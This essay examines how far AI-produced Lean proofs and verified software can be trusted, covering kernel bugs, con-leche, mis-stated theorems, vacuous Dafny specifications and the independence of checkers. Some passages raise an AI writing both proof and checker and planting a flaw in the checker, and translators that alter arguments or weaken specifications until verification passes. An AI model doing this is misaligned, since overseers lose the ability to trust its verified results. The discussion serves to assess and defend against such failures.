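Paulson's other complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and some other systems, the kernel contains only a few basic principles, and developers build complicated definitions from these. The construction is tedious, but a mistake in it can't create a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's history supports him. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that Lean 3 reduced nested definitions to simpler ones outside the kernel, and that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in that kernel. Lean 4 moved this reduction into the kernel for speed, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic.

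Carneiro also found a kernel bug while trying to prove that lean4lean follows Lean's rules, without running a second kernel on anyone's proof. One of the theorems he needed turned out to be false. Lean stores a 20-bit number with each expression to record whether it contains certain variables. When an expression was nested too deeply, the number overflowed. The program printed an error but continued with the value zero, which meant "no variables", and the kernel could then treat two different expressions as equal. A test suite would probably have missed this, because few people would think to test an expression nested millions of levels deep.

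### Kernels that come with a proof

Breitner decided that Lean needed a verified kernel, one proven never to accept a false theorem. His first attempt was a checker that justified each step in a simpler logic based on sets. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work on every proof made it too slow to be practical.

Con-leche doesn't have that drawback because a single proof covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each type in Lean corresponds to a set, and each proof of a statement corresponds to a member of that statement's set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't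 accept a proof of a contradiction.

This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, and it doesn't slow the kernel down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might be inconsistent. A second ordinary kernel can't do this, because if the logic were inconsistent, every kernel that implemented it faithfully would accept the same false theorems.

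The guarantee still assumes, among other things, that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Mathematicians have relied on set theory for about a century, but they can't remove this assumption entirely. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean's system is consistent has to assume something stronger.

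Another assumption is that con-leche's proof is valid. The official Lean kernel checked it, and that kernel has had bugs. The argument is not fully circular, because a bug in the official kernel would matter only if the proof relied on it, by accident or by design. Checking the proof with other kernels would reduce the risk further.

The proof also concerns con-leche's source code, while the computer runs a compiled program. The compiler, or the software that handles very large numbers, could introduce an error. To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler error would now have to affect both languages in the same way to get a false proof past both programs. The operating system and hardware could also fail, which is one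 reason to repeat a check on different machines.

A proof of correctness applies only to the rules it describes, so when Lean's developers change the kernel's logic, Breitner has to update con-leche and repair its proof. Size is another limit. De Moura reports that one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and that exporting a whole proof to separate kernels, as is done now, won't scale to the proposed billion-line libraries.

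### When Claude helps write both the proof and the checker

Claude helped Alpöge find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, wrote one of the kernels that accepted it, and was the model behind the coding agent that Sutherland used to run the checks. This overlap looks bad by the usual standard that a checker should have a separate origin from the work it checks. The medical-image models that Jin and colleagues tested were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable wrong answers from other models.

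Con-leche differs from a model judge because Claude makes no judgement when the kernel runs. If Claude had misunderstood one of Lean's rules while writing con-leche, the mistake would have been in the code, and con-leche's consistency proof should have failed, much as Carneiro's did when he ran into the overflow bug. The much older official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. For any mistake that could lead to a contradiction, it therefore matters little that Claude wrote con-leche, for the same reason that it matters little who wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

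Shared origin matters more for anything that the consistency proof doesn't cover. A kernel needs supporting code to read the export and report the result, and an error in that code could lead to the wrong theorem being checked or the wrong verdict being displayed. A model that wrote both a proof and its checker could also plant a flaw in the checker for the proof to exploit. The Collatz disproof shows that a proof can be tailored to a checker's weaknesses, although nobody has found signs of this in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

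The verdict on that proof doesn't depend on con-leche. Chris Bailey's nanoda, which is written in Rust, accepted the full export, as did several third-party checkers. The official kernel and lean4lean accepted every compiled file. Without con-leche and con-ron, mathematicians would lose the strongest protection against a bug common to the remaining kernels, but several programs by other authors would still have accepted the proof. Sutherland's use of Claude Code is a smaller concern, since he published the files and commands and other people repeated the main steps.

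Someone also has to read the consistency theorem and decide whether it guarantees what con-leche's users think it does. If Claude had stated a weaker theorem and Breitner had missed the difference, every kernel could still correctly accept its proof. Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but the Lean Language Reference warns that it can't establish that the statement is the one they intended.

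## Does a checked proof answer the question that was asked?

People usually pose mathematical questions in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formal statements before a kernel can check anything. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, uses a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem to show how this translation can go wrong. In ordinary notation it is

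for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A Lean statement of the theorem that covers all natural numbers is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because a definition only has to be meaningful, not true.

This mistake is fairly safe, because a sound kernel will reject every proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone excluded zero but wrote n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, the kernel would accept Fermat's own argument for that case, even if the statement were labelled as the full theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users can give any statement a famous name, or even redefine the natural numbers so that a statement looks like Fermat's but means something else.

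Some flaws in formal statements are harder to see. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean assigns it one. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Mathematicians worked out that the value is about −0.98, and the current version explicitly excludes s = 1.

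Other people wrote the formal statement long before Levent Alpöge had a proof of it, so the statement and the proof had separate origins. A person or AI that writes both can end up, deliberately or not, with a provable statement that doesn't match the original problem. Fukui therefore wants more scrutiny of statements chosen by the proof's author, and suggests a public registry where experts formally state famous problems before anyone solves them.

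### What people still have to read

Miranda (2026) writes in *Asking the Right Question*, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." The statements a human has to check can be much shorter than the proofs. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a complete Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that the proofs totalled 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26% of the proofs' size.

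Those few pages are difficult to check, however, because they introduce 218 new definitions for 38 theorems. Many people have read Mathlib's definitions, but someone still has to compare each new one with its standard meaning. The file on the closest vector problem, which underlies some cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, defines its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. A hardness result in that file has its usual meaning only if those definitions are correct. OpenAI's records describe the whole project as "agent-reviewed", so they don't show that a human specialist compared the statements with the original questions.

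One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which holds that an algebra built from a certain kind of infinite group determines the group. Within a day, a critique claimed that the constructed groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it. The critique itself looked machine-written. Four weeks later the dispute had not been resolved, and some participants were asking language models which side was right.

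Kallel and El Louadi's own account implies that proof checking should have settled the critic's main point, although they present the dispute as one it couldn't settle. The formal statement explicitly requires the disputed property and defines it in the standard way, so if the kernel correctly accepted the proof, the constructed groups have that property. An expert still has to check the other definitions. One of them, for example, tests a second property only on spaces up to a certain size, and the kernel can't establish whether that restriction is harmless.

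OpenAI's October 2026 release was much larger, with 722 papers. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those, or roughly one in eight, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to expect problems with the other Lean files, but by mid-November nobody had systematically compared their statements with the papers.

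Sometimes the statement alone is long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it.

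That evidence is good, but it covers only one kind of error in the definitions. The classification says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and the proof would have failed. But the theorem would be weaker and still provable if the error had let extra groups onto the list.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no software can certify a translation, because a program can compare two formal statements but only a person can judge whether either expresses the informal question. Software can still provide evidence that a translation is correct. Fukui notes that Andrew Sutherland linked Mathlib's Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis to inequalities about whole numbers that don't mention the zeta function's zeros. Mathematicians already knew that these inequalities are equivalent to the hypothesis,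 so the links would probably have failed if Mathlib's statement were wrong.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released a paper and about 230,000 lines of Lean code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) stresses that the version without a force is harder and more interesting.

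Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it gives no assurance about the written proof. An AI that translates a proof into Lean typically keeps revising until the kernel accepts the result, and nothing forces it to keep the original argument. To demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the code even though the written proof was wrong.

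They report two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is in a lemma about an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function and φ is the solution. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m. The two versions of the lemma are

- paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs information about one more derivative of F.

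The paper's argument for the stronger bound is short enough to check by hand. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its component at frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Solving the equation loses one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives loses m more, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power above 2, so a power of 3 is enough. The Lean proof keeps an unnecessary fourth power. For this lemma, the written version looks correct and the Lean version is only less sharp.

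The second mismatch is more substantial. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by one measure of the velocity, while the Lean version also uses a measure of how quickly the velocity varies in space. The two bounds are hard to compare, and the Lean proof takes a different route that avoids a theorem the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that either written step is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as one about the formal statement, but both examples concern intermediate steps.

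These mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma or learn the method and assumes that the kernel has checked the paper's version. They make no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

Formalising a proof can expose an error that the AI is unable to repair. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a paper claiming that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer suggested formalising the proof, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean code. The work revealed a gap. The paper showed that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but its argument required that they never take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. If the agents had found a way around the gap, Lean would have accepted the proof and Fukui might never have noticed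 the mistake.

### Must a translator sometimes fail?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial p and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then N doesn't exist and neither does r. No algorithm can tell for every polynomial whether N exists. This would remain true even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

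Lean may not reveal that N doesn't exist. For the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no N. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem matters less in practice than the paper suggests by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". It applies to a translator that must give a definite answer for every possible input, but not to one that could ask the author to prove that N exists. It therefore limits a translator's coverage but not the accuracy of the translations it does give. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet programmers routinely write programs that clearly do. Mathematicians also normally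 prove that an object exists before using it.

The theorem doesn't show how often today's systems mistranslate. One troubling case comes from Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists the project as a milestone. But Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had reported that 56% of that book's target statements had been formalised. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. The complaint covers one book, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole project.

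### Programs with proofs of very little

Programmers can attach formal statements to code as well. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, an `ensures` clause states what must be true when a piece of code finishes, and the verifier tries to prove it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
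- The verifier accepts the proof, but nothing ties the proof to the specification.
- The proof is tied to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

Suppose a user wants the largest number in a list. If the code has no `ensures` clause, the verifier can accept it without proving anything about the largest number. If the code has an `ensures` clause that refers to the specification, but the specification only requires a result of at least 0, a program that always returns 0 will pass, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

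Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code that software converts to Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt 1,447 programming problems ten times each. They checked whether each program the verifier accepted had at least one `ensures` clause that mentioned something defined in the specification.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Share of accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | Share of accepted programs tied to the specification |
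|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The last column doesn't show that the other 97 to 98% of proofs were empty, because a clause such as "the result is twice the input" can express the whole requirement without mentioning a separate specification. But about nine in ten accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, so the verifier had proved only more basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. The model was probably copying the example in its prompt, which had no `ensures` clause either. Most of the programs were fine, but the evidence for this is that 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed that benchmark's basic tests, not that the programs were verified.

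In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which rejects any program whose proof isn't tied to the specification. It fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one set of problems in the language Rust and 1,545 of 6,870 on another. Of these verified programs, 11.5% and 14.8%, respectively, failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or errors in converting Dafny to Rust could explain some of the failures, but inadequate specifications are an obvious possible cause.

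They then ran a stricter check on the 1,316 programs from the second set that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. This check turns each program's formal specification into a separate program and tests whether it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Only 40.7% passed both this check and the benchmark's other checks. A correct program can have a specification so weak that the proof would not have caught a mistake.

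### Automatic tests for empty statements

Software can find some bad statements without knowing what the author meant. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe a set of such checks, which they developed while translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean.

Mei and Douglas's vacuity check looks for statements with no real content. It tests whether one of Lean's simplest tactics can prove the statement outright. It also replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. For example, anything follows from the assumption that x is both greater than 3 and less than 2. Mei and Douglas added the check after a model approved a formula with contradictory assumptions.

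Their numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. One formula in the reference work is

Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

where Γ is the gamma function and s is not a whole number. At s = 1/2, both sides are about 3.14. If an AI had written Γ(1 + s) instead of Γ(1 − s), the left side would be about 1.57 and the check would fail.

Both checks miss statements that are true but weaker than intended. The n = 4 case of Fermat's Last Theorem would pass the vacuity check because its proof is not trivial. A formula restricted to too few numbers would pass the numerical check because it is still true at every sample point. If the AI forgot to exclude whole numbers from the gamma formula, the numerical check would detect the error only if it sampled a whole number. It also can't test definitions or many statements about limits and infinite sums.

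Mei and Douglas combined these checks with two reviews by language models. In one, a model compares the Lean statement with the original directly. In the other, one model translates the Lean back into English, and another compares the result with the original. A statement passes only if no check rejects it. Their counts imply these true-accept and false-accept rates.

| Checker | Special functions | Graduate problems | Undergraduate problems |
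|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 55% / 1.7% | 62% / 2.8% | 85% / 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 82% / 9.7% | 89% / 9.4% | 92% / 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 88% / 24.9% | 97% / 22.6% | 99% / 21.6% |

On special functions, a pass from the combined checks multiplies the odds that a statement is correct by about 32, compared with 8.5 for a pass from GPT-5.5 alone. But the combined checks also reject 45% of correct statements, which people then have to review. The improvement can't be attributed to the mechanical checks alone, because the combination also includes an extra model review. The special-function set also suits the numerical check unusually well, and the improvement was smaller on undergraduate problems.

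The labels were sometimes wrong. Experts reviewed the statements that the checks had flagged and found 61 defects among graduate problems that the dataset's makers had labelled correct. They found another 205 in a set of 617 statements from research-level formalisation projects.

### Belief in proofs that nobody has read

Even a correct proof of the right statement may leave mathematicians unsatisfied. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. They argued that long formal verifications can't go through this process because nobody can really read them.

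DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument after OpenAI's October release, which they call "industrial pollution" in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They object that formal statements may misrepresent the questions, that the checking software itself needs checking, and that a proof nobody can understand is of almost no use. The second objection concerns kernels, which have had bugs but now have much stronger safeguards.

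Good evidence supports the first objection, but DeMillo and Lipton's historical example partly supports the opposite conclusion. Euler's formula says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0 instead, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excluded such cases. A sound kernel given a definition that allowed picture frames would have rejected every proof of the formula. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, which the Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis have refuted.

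Their third objection is partly right. DeMillo and Lipton value proofs mainly for ideas that people can reuse elsewhere, and a student can't learn a technique from millions of unreadable lines. But they go too far in calling such a proof effectively useless. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold without that assumption. A checked proof can also be the starting point for a readable one. Fukui reports that within five days someone had rewritten the 17-million-line Riemann proof in 112,827 lines. There is also a 265-page guide for human readers, although it relies on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove.

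Hales cares most about the reliability of mathematics, because science and civilisation depend on it. His own experience shows how much human readers can miss. According to Fukui, referees spent years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture and were still only 99% certain of it. Hales (2019) reports in *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking* that the formal version uncovered and corrected hundreds of errors. Years after publishing one of his important papers, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky likewise found that a key lemma in it was wrong. Fukui says the error went unnoticed for so long because nobody checks a trusted author's technical arguments in detail.

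Formal proof can provide this reliability without providing understanding, so Hales's case doesn't answer the third objection. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and defend its formal definitions there. This would be worthwhile even for people who fully trust the kernel, because the audience could question whether the definitions match the original problem.

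## Why do the most independent checks tend to cover the least?

Unlike Lean's kernel, mathematicians can judge whether a formal definition means what its author intended, but they might also be swayed by a persuasive paper. Other checks involve a similar tradeoff. Proof checkers and tests don't rely on the generator's explanations but apply to few outputs, while people and model judges can assess almost anything but often repeat the generator's mistakes.

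Among checks that are reasonably accurate and give a verdict quickly, those whose errors are least related to the generator's tend to apply to the smallest share of outputs and properties. Without the accuracy requirement, the claim that independent checks cover little would be false, because a coin toss is independent of every AI system and applies to every output. No common scale exists for comparing a kernel's coverage with a doctor's, so the case for the narrower claim rests mostly on reasoning about where checkers get their standards.

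### Few tasks have a written standard

A mechanical check needs a standard to compare the output with. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes a specification as a definition of "correct" that doesn't depend on the AI that wrote the code. This separation makes the check independent, but the check can cover only what somebody has written down.

Some tasks come with a good standard, such as the one published for the compression format zlib in 1996. Where none exists, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For example, a simple sorting program could try every possible order of a list until it found one in which no number was smaller than the number before it. This would be too slow to be practical, because a list of ten different numbers has 3,628,800 orders. But an AI could write a fast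 sorting program and prove that the two always give the same result.

Most work has no such definition of correctness. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define fairly precisely what an engine should do, but a good seat depends on guidelines, customers' wishes and taste.

Even ordinary programs follow rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break such rules but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop might accept the same discount code twice without crashing.

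Software can still check parts of an output when there is no standard for judging the whole. In a business plan, it can confirm that the monthly costs add up to the annual total, but not that customers will want the product.

### Broad checkers learn from the same material

To judge whether customers will want a product, a checker needs to know a lot about people, prices and competitors. A model judge learned most of this from text that the generator probably learned from too, and models often make the same mistakes. A human expert also has personal experience, but may have read the same books and may anchor on the AI's answer.

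This explains why many broad checkers share the generator's errors, but it doesn't show that they must. A shopkeeper who has sold similar products for twenty years has evidence that never reached the web. So does a model trained on a company's private sales records. But this evidence makes a checker more independent only on the questions it bears on. Sales records help to judge the plan's sales forecast, but not its legal advice.

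### Slow checks can be both broad and independent

The company could also try selling the product in a few shops. The result wouldn't depend on what the AI had read or how well it had argued. Experiments can test claims in medicine, farming, education and advertising without a formal definition of success for the whole field, although each experiment needs a measurable outcome.

Experiments take time. Suppose 5% of visitors to an online shop buy something, and an AI predicts that its new page layout will raise this to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, the shop must show the old and new layouts to about 31,000 visitors each. With 1,000 visitors a day, this takes about two months, whereas a model judge can assess the layout in seconds.

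A user can sometimes check an AI's output by waiting for the outcome. That takes a day for a forecast of tomorrow's weather, but ten years for a ten-year economic forecast. A single outcome may also be weak evidence, since a patient can recover despite the wrong treatment. Other tests would be too harmful to run, such as flooding a city to test an evacuation plan.

Having experts do the task without seeing the AI's answer is another counterexample. For example, a doctor can diagnose a patient from scratch, and the hospital can then compare that diagnosis with the AI's. This works for nearly any task that experts do, but it takes about as much work as doing the task without AI. It is also less independent than an experiment, because a case that is hard for the AI may be hard for the doctor too.

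These counterexamples suggest that the trade-off is between independence, coverage and speed. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Check | Independence from the generator's errors | What it can judge | Usual time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | High, once the statement is fixed | Formal statements with proofs | Seconds to hours |
| Test or lookup | High, if its author didn't misread the task in the same way | Outputs with a stored result or record | Seconds to minutes |
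| Model judge | Often low | Almost anything | Seconds to minutes |
| Expert who sees the AI's answer | Moderate | Almost anything in the expert's field | Minutes to hours |
| Expert who doesn't see it | Fairly high | Almost anything in the expert's field | Hours to weeks |
| Experiment or later outcome | High | Anything with a measurable result | Days to years |

People can sometimes avoid even this three-way trade-off by doing the slow part in advance. The kernel con-leche checked Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in just over three minutes, but mathematicians had spent years building Mathlib, the library that defines its terms. Likewise, a company that has kept the results of a thousand past experiments can compare new advice with them in seconds. Where somebody has already done such work, a check can be independent, fairly broad and fast. Such checks become possible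 in more areas as people write more standards and record more results.

### A narrow perfect check against a broad imperfect one

A check that never accepts an error can be less useful than one that often does, if it applies to far fewer outputs. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct. A broad check applies to all of them and accepts 95% of the correct ones (760) and 30% of the wrong ones (60). A narrow check accepts 95% of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, but it applies to only a fifth of the outputs. If that fifth has the same mix of right and wrong, the narrow check accepts 152 of the 160 correct outputs in it.

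| What the user does | Correct outputs released | Wrong outputs released | Share of releases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything without a check | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Uses the broad check | 760 | 60 | 7% |
| Uses the narrow check and releases the rest unchecked | 792 | 160 | 17% |
| Uses the narrow check and withholds the rest | 152 | 0 | 0% |

Releasing the unchecked outputs wastes most of the narrow check's accuracy. The check would have to cover about 70% of outputs for this policy to match the broad check's 7% error rate. Withholding the unchecked outputs removes every error, but the user gets only 15% of the outputs.

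Which check is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct release is worth £1 and a wrong one costs £L, the broad check brings in 760 − 60L pounds. The narrow check brings in 792 − 160L if the user releases the unchecked outputs and 152 if the user withholds them. Ignoring the cost of the checks, the broad check is best when L is between about 0.32 and 10. A wrong product description might fall in that range. A wrong drug dose would cost far more than ten times what a right one is worth, so it would be better to use the narrow check and withhold everything unchecked.

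The narrow check's value also depends on where the errors are. If half of the 200 errors were in the fifth of outputs it covers, and the other outputs were released unchecked, 11% of releases would be wrong instead of 17%. But developers can train a generator against a mechanical check, which may make the generator most accurate where the check applies. If only 10 of the 200 errors were in that fifth, 19% of releases would be wrong, hardly better than with no check.

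### What the proof about lean-zip covers

The unchecked part of a program often can't be withheld, because a proof usually covers only some of the program's properties and people run the whole program. The compression program lean-zip is an example.

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the zlib compression library into Lean with little human guidance. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed the original library's tests. It then proved that

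decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than one gigabyte. The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. The kind of theorem wasn't new, since Senjak (2018) had already proved in Coq, as Rocq was then called, that a decompression program reverses a compression program. The novelty was how little work people had to do.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in lean-zip with Claude. Its author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code had proofs and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and record any crashes. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

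One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. When a 156-byte file was labelled as containing several exabytes of data, the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the stated size, and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory, but its 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write past the end of them. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

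| Property | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Decompression restores data under one gigabyte | Proof |
| Decompression restores larger data | Tests at most, since the theorem stops at one gigabyte |
| Compressed files are smaller than the originals | None from the theorem, which a program that merely copied its input would satisfy |
| The program works with files from other zlib software | The original library's tests, since the theorem concerns only files that lean-zip compressed |
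| The program is fast and uses little memory | None from the theorem |
| The archive reader handles malicious files | None, and fuzzing found a crash |
| The compiler, runtime and hardware work correctly | Assumed, and fuzzing found a bug in the runtime |

It is still impressive that 105 million runs found no memory errors in a kind of code that has had many of them. Researchers saw a similar pattern years earlier in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Their tests found no bugs in the optimisation steps that the proof covered, but found some in an earlier part of the compiler that it didn't cover.

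### Is AI widening formal coverage?

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Few projects could put that much work into a proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to reduce the work of writing proofs so much that people could verify much more software, and events since then largely support him.

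Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzz-tested these libraries. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. A fuzz test shows that a program ran without failing on the inputs tried, while the corresponding theorem is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

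EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 of these test programs. Claude failed to prove some others. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which would have taken one person almost 13,000 years at CompCert's pace of 14,000 lines a year. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because AI-written proofs can be much longer than they need to be, but the fall in human effort is real. By Theorem's own estimate, translating 1,276 textbook statements and their proofs from Rocq to Lean in a different project, *lf-lean*, took two person-days of human work instead of 2.75 person-years.

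The proofs were also useful in practice. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

This greatly increases the number of programs that formal checks cover, but it increases the kinds of property they check much less. Almost no program should crash, so the researchers could apply one rule to 123 libraries without working out what each one was for, but a library that passes can still return the wrong answer. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's own implicit rules, and the simplest worked best. Where nobody has written a standard, people still use the broad but less independent checker.

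Some recent proofs cover richer properties. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions, in more than three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library. Compression formats and cryptography are favourable cases because experts had already defined precisely what such software should do.

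Researchers can sometimes create a standard where none exists. In the same Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time. According to OpenNET, the remaining 850 or so disagreements were all known edge cases. This method needs a trusted program to copy, so it can't supply a standard for a new kind of task.

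A proof about a program also needs a description of the computer that runs it. Anthropic's proofs assume a simplified Linux system and a RISC-V processor, and they don't cover programs with several threads, libraries that load while the program runs, or hardware faults. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run the libraries covered by the proofs on x86 or ARM processors (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

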